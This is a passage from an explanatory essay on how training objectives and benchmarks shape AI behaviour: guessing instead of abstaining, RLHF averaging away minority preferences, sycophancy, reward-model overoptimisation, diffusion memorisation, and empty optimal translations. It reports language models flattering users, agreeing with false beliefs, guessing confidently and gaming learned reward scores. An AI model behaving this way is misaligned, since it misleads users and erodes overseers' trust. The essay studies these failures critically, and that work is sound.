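o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When the question included a statement that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% correct, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

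Models are not trained directly on benchmark scores, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for these scores by using them to choose data, methods and finished models. This is plausible, though they don't measure how many of today's errors it explains. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a more cautious model while most benchmarks still penalise caution.

### Tests with stated penalties

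In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if it judged that they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
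| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the question included the grading, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model used its second look to pick the better answer.

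Stating the penalty for errors helped even without the safeguard. With a perfect score of 1 and a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered far too often given how accurate they were.

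A penalty for wrong answers works only as well as the model's estimate of its own reliability. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that wrong answers don't always come from guessing and that a model can be confident in a false one. A model that has read on thousands of pages that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck may repeat the claim with high confidence, and it would give the same answer if asked twice. Comparing two answers works better for questions about birthdays, where two guesses will rarely match.

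Developers can also change the training reward instead of the instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and added a reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This is more direct evidence that scoring shapes behaviour, though it comes from experiments, not products in use.

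It is unclear which penalty to apply when testing products, because users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) runs such a test on commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Without telling the systems, it deducts 4 points for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. This measures how cautious a product is as sold, but the examiner chose the threshold, and a user looking for ideas might prefer a system that guesses more. The experiments with stated penalties and training rewards also do not test the larger prediction that developers would release models with fewer errors if the main leaderboards changed their grading.

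## Chat assistants: what a model of human preferences averages away

Nobody has a formula for a good answer from a chat assistant, so developers ask human raters to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict the raters' choices. Finally, they train the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

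The score is a proxy, as spending was for medical need. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls it a surrogate for the underlying utility and asks what guarantees remain once a model is trained to maximize it, even if it fits the raters' choices well. One can calculate each step's exact optimum. Fitting the score can discard information about how much people care, and training the assistant to maximize it can turn a modest majority preference into near-unanimity in the assistant's answers.

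### The best reward model for divided raters

Let r_A and r_B be the scores of answers A and B. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a rater picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training minimises the log loss on the raters' choices. Log loss is strictly proper, so if 60% of raters pick A, the best scores are those for which the formula gives 0.6:

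r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

This lead depends on how many people chose each answer, not on how strongly the minority cares. Suppose each rater picks the answer they value more, and the raters value the answers as follows.

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The majority would hardly mind getting B, while A is useless to the minority. B has the higher average value, but the reward model scores A higher. If the minority had valued A at 0.9, A's average would be 0.96 and its higher score would be correct. The raters would have made the same choices in both cases, so no method that uses only those choices can distinguish the two cases.

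*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In its example, a company asks students to rate a chatbot that gives advice on college admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grants less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

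Real choices can show something about how strongly people feel, because people waver when they hardly care. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values in the table multiplied by five. The majority then pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always pick B. Overall, B wins 56% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score. If the multiplier is ten, people waver less, and A wins again with 53%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that many such choices from one person would reveal that person's values. But developers usually pool choices from many unlabelled people, each of whom may have supplied only one.

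### More than two answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that with more answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule, if raters compare every pair equally often and data are unlimited. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other answers.

Suppose each rater again always ranks the answers the same way, but there is now a third answer, C. The majority rank C last, and the minority rank it between B and A.

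| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, about 0.3 above A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The fitted scores imply that A would beat B only 42% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a formula that fits every individual may not fit the population.

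*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Here the count picks the answer with the higher average value, but only because of where C happened to fall in each group's ranking. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first again.

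Pooling is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as it might when raters are merely careless. They also note that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme values, which hurts the students who need grants but could protect against a small group with extreme demands.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range indicates that raters disagree. They tested it on data from Anthropic, in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model was not told which standard applied to each pair. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

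| Reward model and data | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| With ranges, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| With ranges, both, judged by the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the bottom of the range roughly halved the ordinary model's failures but slightly reduced helpfulness. The experiment scored prepared answers and did not train an assistant. The ranges also come from the same choices, so they can show that people disagree but can't reliably show how much each side cares.

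### From 60% to 98%

For the second step, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The designer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. Combining the sums gives

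−β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). It is highest when the two are equal, so the optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two answers, training multiplies the starting odds of A by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). A 60% preference gives a lead of ln 1.5, so the multiplier is 1.5 to the power 1/β. For β = 0.1 that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the two answers started with equal odds, the assistant now gives A 98% of the time.

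| β | 51% prefer A | 55% prefer A | 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Often this is what the designer wants. If B contains a mistake that 40% of raters missed, an assistant that gave B 40% of the time would be worse. But if A and B are two reasonable views on a question of taste or politics, people who prefer B will almost never see it.

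The starting model's odds affect the result too. Suppose it gives A 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer B. With β = 1, the trained assistant will still give A 98.5% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse" and warns that it could make a model discard minority opinions. The bias comes from the starting model, and replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family doesn't remove it.

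Developers can also skip the second round of training and instead have the model write N answers, then keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, selects more strongly for high scores as N grows.

### Flattery

Now suppose answer A agrees with a user's mistaken belief and answer B corrects it. If raters slightly prefer A, the second step will make agreement much more common. Researchers call unwarranted agreement and flattery "sycophancy".

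*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study, found sycophancy in all five assistants it examined, which are now long out of date. When the user asked Claude 1.3 if it was sure, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In 15,000 comparisons by human raters, matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they preferred, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

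Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Some kinds of sycophancy increased when reinforcement learning trained the model to raise its score, while using the score to pick the best of several answers (best-of-N sampling) reduced others. The model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

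In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, four days after the rollout began. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

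Before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users' approval was a poor check because the new reward also measured approval. The health-care algorithm had passed a similar test when its cost predictions matched actual costs. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its explanation is the company's own early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

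### When pursuing the score increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which the second step makes sycophancy worse. For a given prompt, agreement with the user's mistake becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's answers that agree with the mistake than among those that correct it.

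This amounts to comparing average scores when the penalty is strong, but a few answers with very high scores can decide the result when it is weak. Suppose half of the starting model's answers correct the user and score 1. Of the answers that agree with the user, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 2. Corrections have the higher average score, and training with β = 1 lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 38%, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to over 99.9%.

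Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They added a user's wrong guess or an unjustified challenge to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others, which may help explain the mixed results in 2023.

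They propose subtracting an amount λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest deduction that prevents agreement from rising above its starting level is

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is below m₀

In the example with charming answers and β = 0.1, λ is 0.77. They haven't tested this on a trained assistant, but they cite work from 2024 in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The deduction requires software that reliably recognises agreement with a false belief, and the assistant may learn to exploit that software's errors too.

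### How biased are the raters?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta question whether raters' taste for agreement explains much. Earlier studies often counted all agreement as sycophancy, even when the user was right. The Meta researchers used a language model to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

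| Source of comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable answers was modest, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. However, they didn't train any models on these comparisons, and the second step can magnify a modest preference. In the Anthropic data, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time. If the answers differed in no other way and the model started out equally likely to give either, the optimal model for β = 0.1 would give the more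 agreeable one 97% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this figure doesn't predict how an actual assistant would behave.

The source of the ratings seems to affect whether they favor agreeable answers. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4 percentage point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2.3 point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that ratings are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the false claim. The result fits this conjecture because Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

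Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions told the judge to reward answers that validate the user's views. For each value, they trained one small model on its instructions and another on instructions for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for models trained on the original values and 36.9% for those trained on the opposites, and the difference was still growing. They had searched for 20 values likely to cause this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites and others decreased it.

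Telling the assistant who the user is might help with the pooling problem, but it can also make the assistant more likely to agree when it shouldn't. In tests of 14 models, adding a short profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that, for questions of truth or safety, one assistant for everyone may be better than a personalised one.

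### When a higher score means a worse answer

The reward model described so far fits the raters' choices as well as possible. A real one learns from limited data and makes mistakes, and the second step steers the assistant toward answers that score well because of those mistakes. The statistical review mentions repetitive and overly long answers as typical results.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained assistants on the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the gold score.

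As the assistants pursued the learned score, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

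Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. Increasing β made training settle earlier, much as stopping sooner would, but did not improve the best quality available at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

For quality to fall, the errors in the scores must be worse among the unusual answers that score highest. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the learned score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, half of any gain in the score is real on average, so quality keeps rising.

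Later work has extended these results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across model sizes and training methods, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far one should pursue a score learned from M comparisons. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality over the starting model is at most

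s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where s is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K the KL divergence allowed, and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit that the data can support. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3.

They tested the predicted dependence on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. The square root of ln M fitted the best achievable gain far better than M or the square root of M, though ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The square root of ln M rises by only 40% over that range, so extra comparisons bring diminishing returns.

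### Three causes with different remedies

The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured comes from excess risk, the gap between the learned reward model and the best one. More comparisons, larger reward models and earlier stopping all help with this problem. The experiment excluded disagreement and bias among raters by design, because its gold model was a single, consistent judge.

More comparisons from the same raters will not correct a shared bias towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure to model them. They see this as a reason to use explicit rules or AI feedback instead. But AI feedback can carry the same bias, as the grading instructions that rewarded validation show. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative raters and a better balance between claims that deserve agreement and claims that need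 correction.

More data also won't show how much the minority cares if all the data are choices. A developer would have to ask raters how strongly they feel, or record who they are, and then decide how to weigh one group against another. The developer can't avoid this decision, because the Borda count already implies a default weighting.

A stronger penalty limits the damage from all three causes, but it also limits the improvement that the ratings were meant to bring. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) criticizes reinforcement learning that uses imperfect measures such as user approval. He recommends instead limiting models to well-defined tasks and training them on simpler measures that are harder to game. Whatever the target, developers need ways to find out what a model has learned to pursue, including the audits for hidden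 objectives described in "Why the gap is hard to verify".

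## Image generators: an exact optimum that nobody wants

Optimizing a chat assistant too far for a learned score can make it worse. For image generators, the best solution to the training objective has a short formula, so we can calculate what perfect training would produce. A generator that reached this solution could only reproduce images from its training set.

Most image generators are diffusion models, like the weather model GenCast. Training repeats four steps:

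1. Pick an image from the training set.
2. Add random noise to every pixel. The amount varies from barely visible to so much that nothing of the image remains.
3. Have the network predict the clean image from the noisy one and the noise level.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction.

Some versions predict the noise instead, which is equivalent because subtracting the noise gives the clean image. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and gets the network's estimate of the clean image. It moves part of the way towards this estimate, then repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

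### The best denoiser copies its training images

As with weather maps, the best prediction under squared error is the probability-weighted average of the possible answers. In training, the clean image behind a noisy image y is always one of the n training images, x₁ to xₙ. Each had the same chance of being picked, so the ones closest to y are the likeliest sources. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimum is

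D(y) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to

exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

and the weights add up to 1. The term ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the two images.

Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only 0 and 10. With a noisy value of 4 and a noise level of 1, the weights of 0 and 10 are proportional to exp(−8) and exp(−18). The second is about 0.000045 times the first, so the best estimate is about 10 × 0.000045, or 0.00045. Although 4 is not much closer to 0 than to 10, the optimal predictor gives 0 more than 99.99% of the weight.

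The predictor's estimates are much less certain at higher noise levels. The table shows how a value of 4 changes, starting from a noise level of 8. Each step halves the noise and moves the value halfway to the best estimate, except the last, which removes all the remaining noise and moves the value all the way to the estimate.

| Noise level | Current value | Best estimate of the clean value |
|---|---|---|
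| 8 | 4.00 | 4.61 |
| 4 | 4.31 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The result is 0, a training example. Any starting value below 5 ends at 0, and any above 5 ends at 10. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains that as the sample gets closer to one training image, that image's weight rises, which pulls the sample closer still. The paper concludes that any originality in a diffusion model must come from its failure to achieve its training objective.

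The designer wants a different optimum, the predictor that is best over the whole population. Suppose 0 and 10 were drawn from a population in which every value between 0 and 10 is equally likely. For a noisy value of 4 and a noise level of 1, this predictor's estimate is 4.0. Sampling with it can produce any value in the range. The population predictor minimises the risk, while the copying predictor minimises only the empirical risk, so the difference between them is estimation error.

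With enough images, the training-set optimum would approach the model the designer wanted, but the number needed is impractically large. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) notes that this optimum inevitably recreates training images unless their number grows exponentially with the number of values in each image.

A classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new examples. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model can't, because once it has fully memorised its training set, it generates copies of the training images.

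### Networks that can't represent the optimum

Real generators do produce new images. Kamb and Ganguli trace this to two limits of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Such a network may compute its output at each pixel from only a small patch of the surrounding image, and it applies the same rule at every pixel. It therefore can't compare the whole noisy image with whole training images, as the copying predictor does.

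Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best predictor that obeys both limits. Its formula is nearly the same, but it compares patches instead of whole images, and a patch can match a training patch from any position, so different parts of a generated image can come from different training images.

In the paper's simplest example, the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image. An unrestricted optimum can generate only those two. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the restricted optimum can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. For example, stripes two pixels wide qualify because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide don't because only three match. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

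The researchers tested the theory by giving the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images. They used four standard collections of small images, including handwritten digits and celebrity faces. For the best-matched network on each collection, the median r² between the formula's images and the network's was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula needs no training, but the researchers had to measure the networks to set its patch size at each noise level.

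The theory also explains a well-known defect. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same errors. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs the rest of the image has.

Many generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. For a public model with these layers, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the copying optimum. Patches therefore explain part of what such a model does.

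Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, dispute that small patches are enough to explain novelty. They trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces. The standard version, with three pooling layers, generated new and fairly realistic faces. Pooling layers shrink the image so that later layers process more of it at once. With four, the network mostly copied training images, and with two, it produced badly distorted faces. Another version kept three pooling layers but had fewer channels, so it could represent less at each point. Its faces were blurred, even though each output pixel depended on an area the same size as in the standard version. Levine and Weiss conclude that a generator succeeds only if the network's built-in tendencies suit the images it has to produce. On this view, a generator must miss the optimum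 to be original, but most ways of missing it produce bad pictures.

### Good images come before copies

Even a network that can copy its training images takes a long time to learn to do so. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels, and generated 10,000 images at various points in training. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

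With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training faces. The network began producing copies of those faces only after about 300 steps per face. With 1,000 faces, a developer could therefore stop anywhere between 100,000 and 300,000 steps and get good images without copies. With 32,768 faces, we would expect copying to begin only after almost 10 million steps.

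A larger training set delays copying, and not only because the network sees each face less often. When the researchers used every face in every step, so that all the networks had seen each face equally often after the same number of steps, copying still started later with more faces.

They think the explanation is the shape of the function the network has to learn. Suppose the training values are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the noise level is 0.1. The copying predictor is then a staircase that maps 4.4 to almost exactly 4 and 4.6 to almost exactly 5. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, and a smooth line through this staircase maps 4.4 to about 4.4, as the population optimum does. So during training, the network comes close to the predictor the designer wants before it moves towards the one that minimises the training loss.

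Using small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, Marion and Wu confirmed in 2026 that the time before a generator starts copying grows in proportion to the size of its training set. They think the question of why large generators rarely copy is largely resolved, because copying would take longer than any reasonable training run. It is less clear what a network learns before it starts copying. In their experiments, the generated images as a group became more like real ones, then less, then more again. Marion and Wu could not explain this and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

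They also found that the usual quality scores can't detect copying, so developers have to search for copies directly. These scores measure how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones overall. Because training images and held-out images come from the same source, a generator that copies its training set scores about equally well against both.

### Copies in public systems

Researchers have found such copies in widely used generators. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports recovering near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, an open-source model with 890 million parameters and 160 million training images. That is fewer than six parameters for each image of 786,432 numbers. The model could hardly have stored its whole training set, but it had stored parts of it. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023)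 reports similar results for other systems, including Midjourney, whose developer has not published the model.

Many of the copied images appeared repeatedly in the training data. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) identified about 50 groups of near-identical images, each with at least 250 members, and tested two versions of Stable Diffusion on their captions. Version 1.4 closely copied images from some of the groups, but only from groups whose captions were also similar. Version 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, copied almost none of these images, though it still copied others.

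Removing duplicates may not be enough to prevent memorisation, because some images are easier to memorise than others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings out of about 6.4 billion allowed by fixed rules, which made copies easy to recognise. The models first memorised strings made of common parts, even when no string appeared twice. Before they copied whole strings, they produced the common parts too often. The researchers compare this to the blandness that people call "slop", and report similar effects in models trained on images. Stopping training before the first full copies appear therefore doesn't guarantee that a generator matches the population.

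Most outputs of large models are not copies, however, and may not depend on any particular training image. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, removed the influence of selected training examples from models to see what the models would have generated without those examples. With enough training data, leaving out any one example, or everything by any one creator, often did not affect a given output. With the copying optimum, leaving out the image it was about to reproduce would change the output completely.

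### The likeliest translation is often empty

Machine translation is a second example of a system that works because it misses an optimum, though here the optimum is in the search for an output, not in training. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation, one word at a time, and the usual aim in 2019 was to output the most probable one. There are far too many translations to check, so most systems used beam search, which builds several partial translations in parallel and keeps only the most probable, often ten.

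In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to identify the most probable translation with certainty. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation already less probable than a complete one it had found. They tested it by translating 2,169 English sentences into German.

| Search method | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
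|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likeliest next word | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search with ten candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation contained no words. This was almost always true for sentences longer than 40 tokens. Forbidding very short translations didn't solve the problem, because the search then tended to pick translations just above the minimum length.

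A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how the most likely output can be atypical. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, which together have a probability of 8%, while 100 heads in a row will almost certainly never come up.

Good translations share probability in the same way. If a long sentence has 10,000 good, equally likely translations with a total probability of 99.9%, each has about 0.01%. An empty translation with a probability of 0.1% is then ten times as likely as any of them, although the model would produce it only about once in a thousand random draws.

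Stahlberg and Byrne still regard the empty translations as a serious failure by the models to represent what a translation should contain, and cite earlier work that blames poor calibration and noisy training data. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) warns that an imperfect search can hide such flaws, and proposes evaluating the model separately from the search.

Even if the model's probabilities were perfect, picking the most likely translation would be the right rule only under zero-one loss, which treats a translation that differs from the reference by one word as no better than an empty one. An alternative is to choose the translation with the highest expected quality. For example, a program can draw 100 translations from the model and keep the one most similar to the others on average. An empty translation shares no words with the rest, so it isn't chosen.

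The best guess for the coin depends on how one measures quality. It has about 60 heads if the goal is to match the number of heads, but it is still 100 heads if the goal is to get as many individual tosses right as possible.

### Does an optimum matter if training never reaches it?

Most large generators never reach the copying optimum, and beam search usually misses the most probable translation. Anyone who judged these systems by their optima would have expected them to be useless. These cases support the general objection to analysing objectives by their optima that the AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*.

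In Turner's view, a loss function is a tool for shaping a network and doesn't have to describe the desired network, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. At each step of training, the loss determines a small change to the network, and the result depends on all of these changes together. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats work even though the trainer doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible.

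Turner argues against trying to make advanced AI safe by finding an objective whose best solutions are all acceptable (outer alignment), then training a system to pursue exactly that objective. Turner considers finding such an objective extremely hard and unnecessary, and quotes the researcher Richard Ngo in support. Ngo thinks an objective matters because training on it shapes a system's goals, so the objective's most extreme optima are less of a worry.

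One reply is that stronger optimisation brings a system closer to the optimum, so a flaw that is harmless now may cause trouble later. Some of the evidence fits this well. Bonnaire and colleagues' networks began to copy training images after enough training, and doubling a network's width halved the time this took. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that translation quality in one test peaked when beam search considered ten candidates, and that translations became too short when it considered more. The chat assistants optimised too far for a learned score are another example.

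But "stronger optimisation" can mean several things, and their effects differ. In Marion and Wu's experiments, which used networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters, larger networks started copying sooner but produced better images before that point. A larger training set also improved the images, and it delayed copying. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that if the set is large enough for the network's size, the network will never copy it, however long training lasts, because it can't represent a function jagged enough to do so. In translation, a more exact search made the results worse, whereas a better model reduced the problem. Stahlberg and Byrne's strongest model preferred an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences, about half as many as the model in the table.

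The two cases also support Turner's objection less than they first appear to. The copying predictor is optimal for one particular set of images, but the designer wants the optimum for the population, and a well-trained generator comes fairly close to it. Log loss is lowest when a translation model assigns the true probabilities, which is a perfectly good optimum. The empty translations come from a separate decision to output only the most likely translation. In both cases, a designer who looked at the minimiser of the risk would have judged the training objective correctly.

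An optimum can predict what an imperfect network will do if one calculates it for only the functions the network can represent. Kamb and Ganguli used such an optimum to predict individual images. The unrestricted optimum also predicted well in some other cases, such as GraphCast, whose smoothing followed the formula for squared error throughout training.

Turner reports a comparison by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that allows for both kinds of result. Shah likens the view that training finds a network with low loss to Newtonian mechanics, and the view of loss as a chisel to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. For image generators, the simpler view goes wrong unless we also consider how long training would take to reach the optimum. Turner is mainly concerned with what future AI systems will care about, which experiments with faces and translations can't settle.

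## Why the gap is hard to verify

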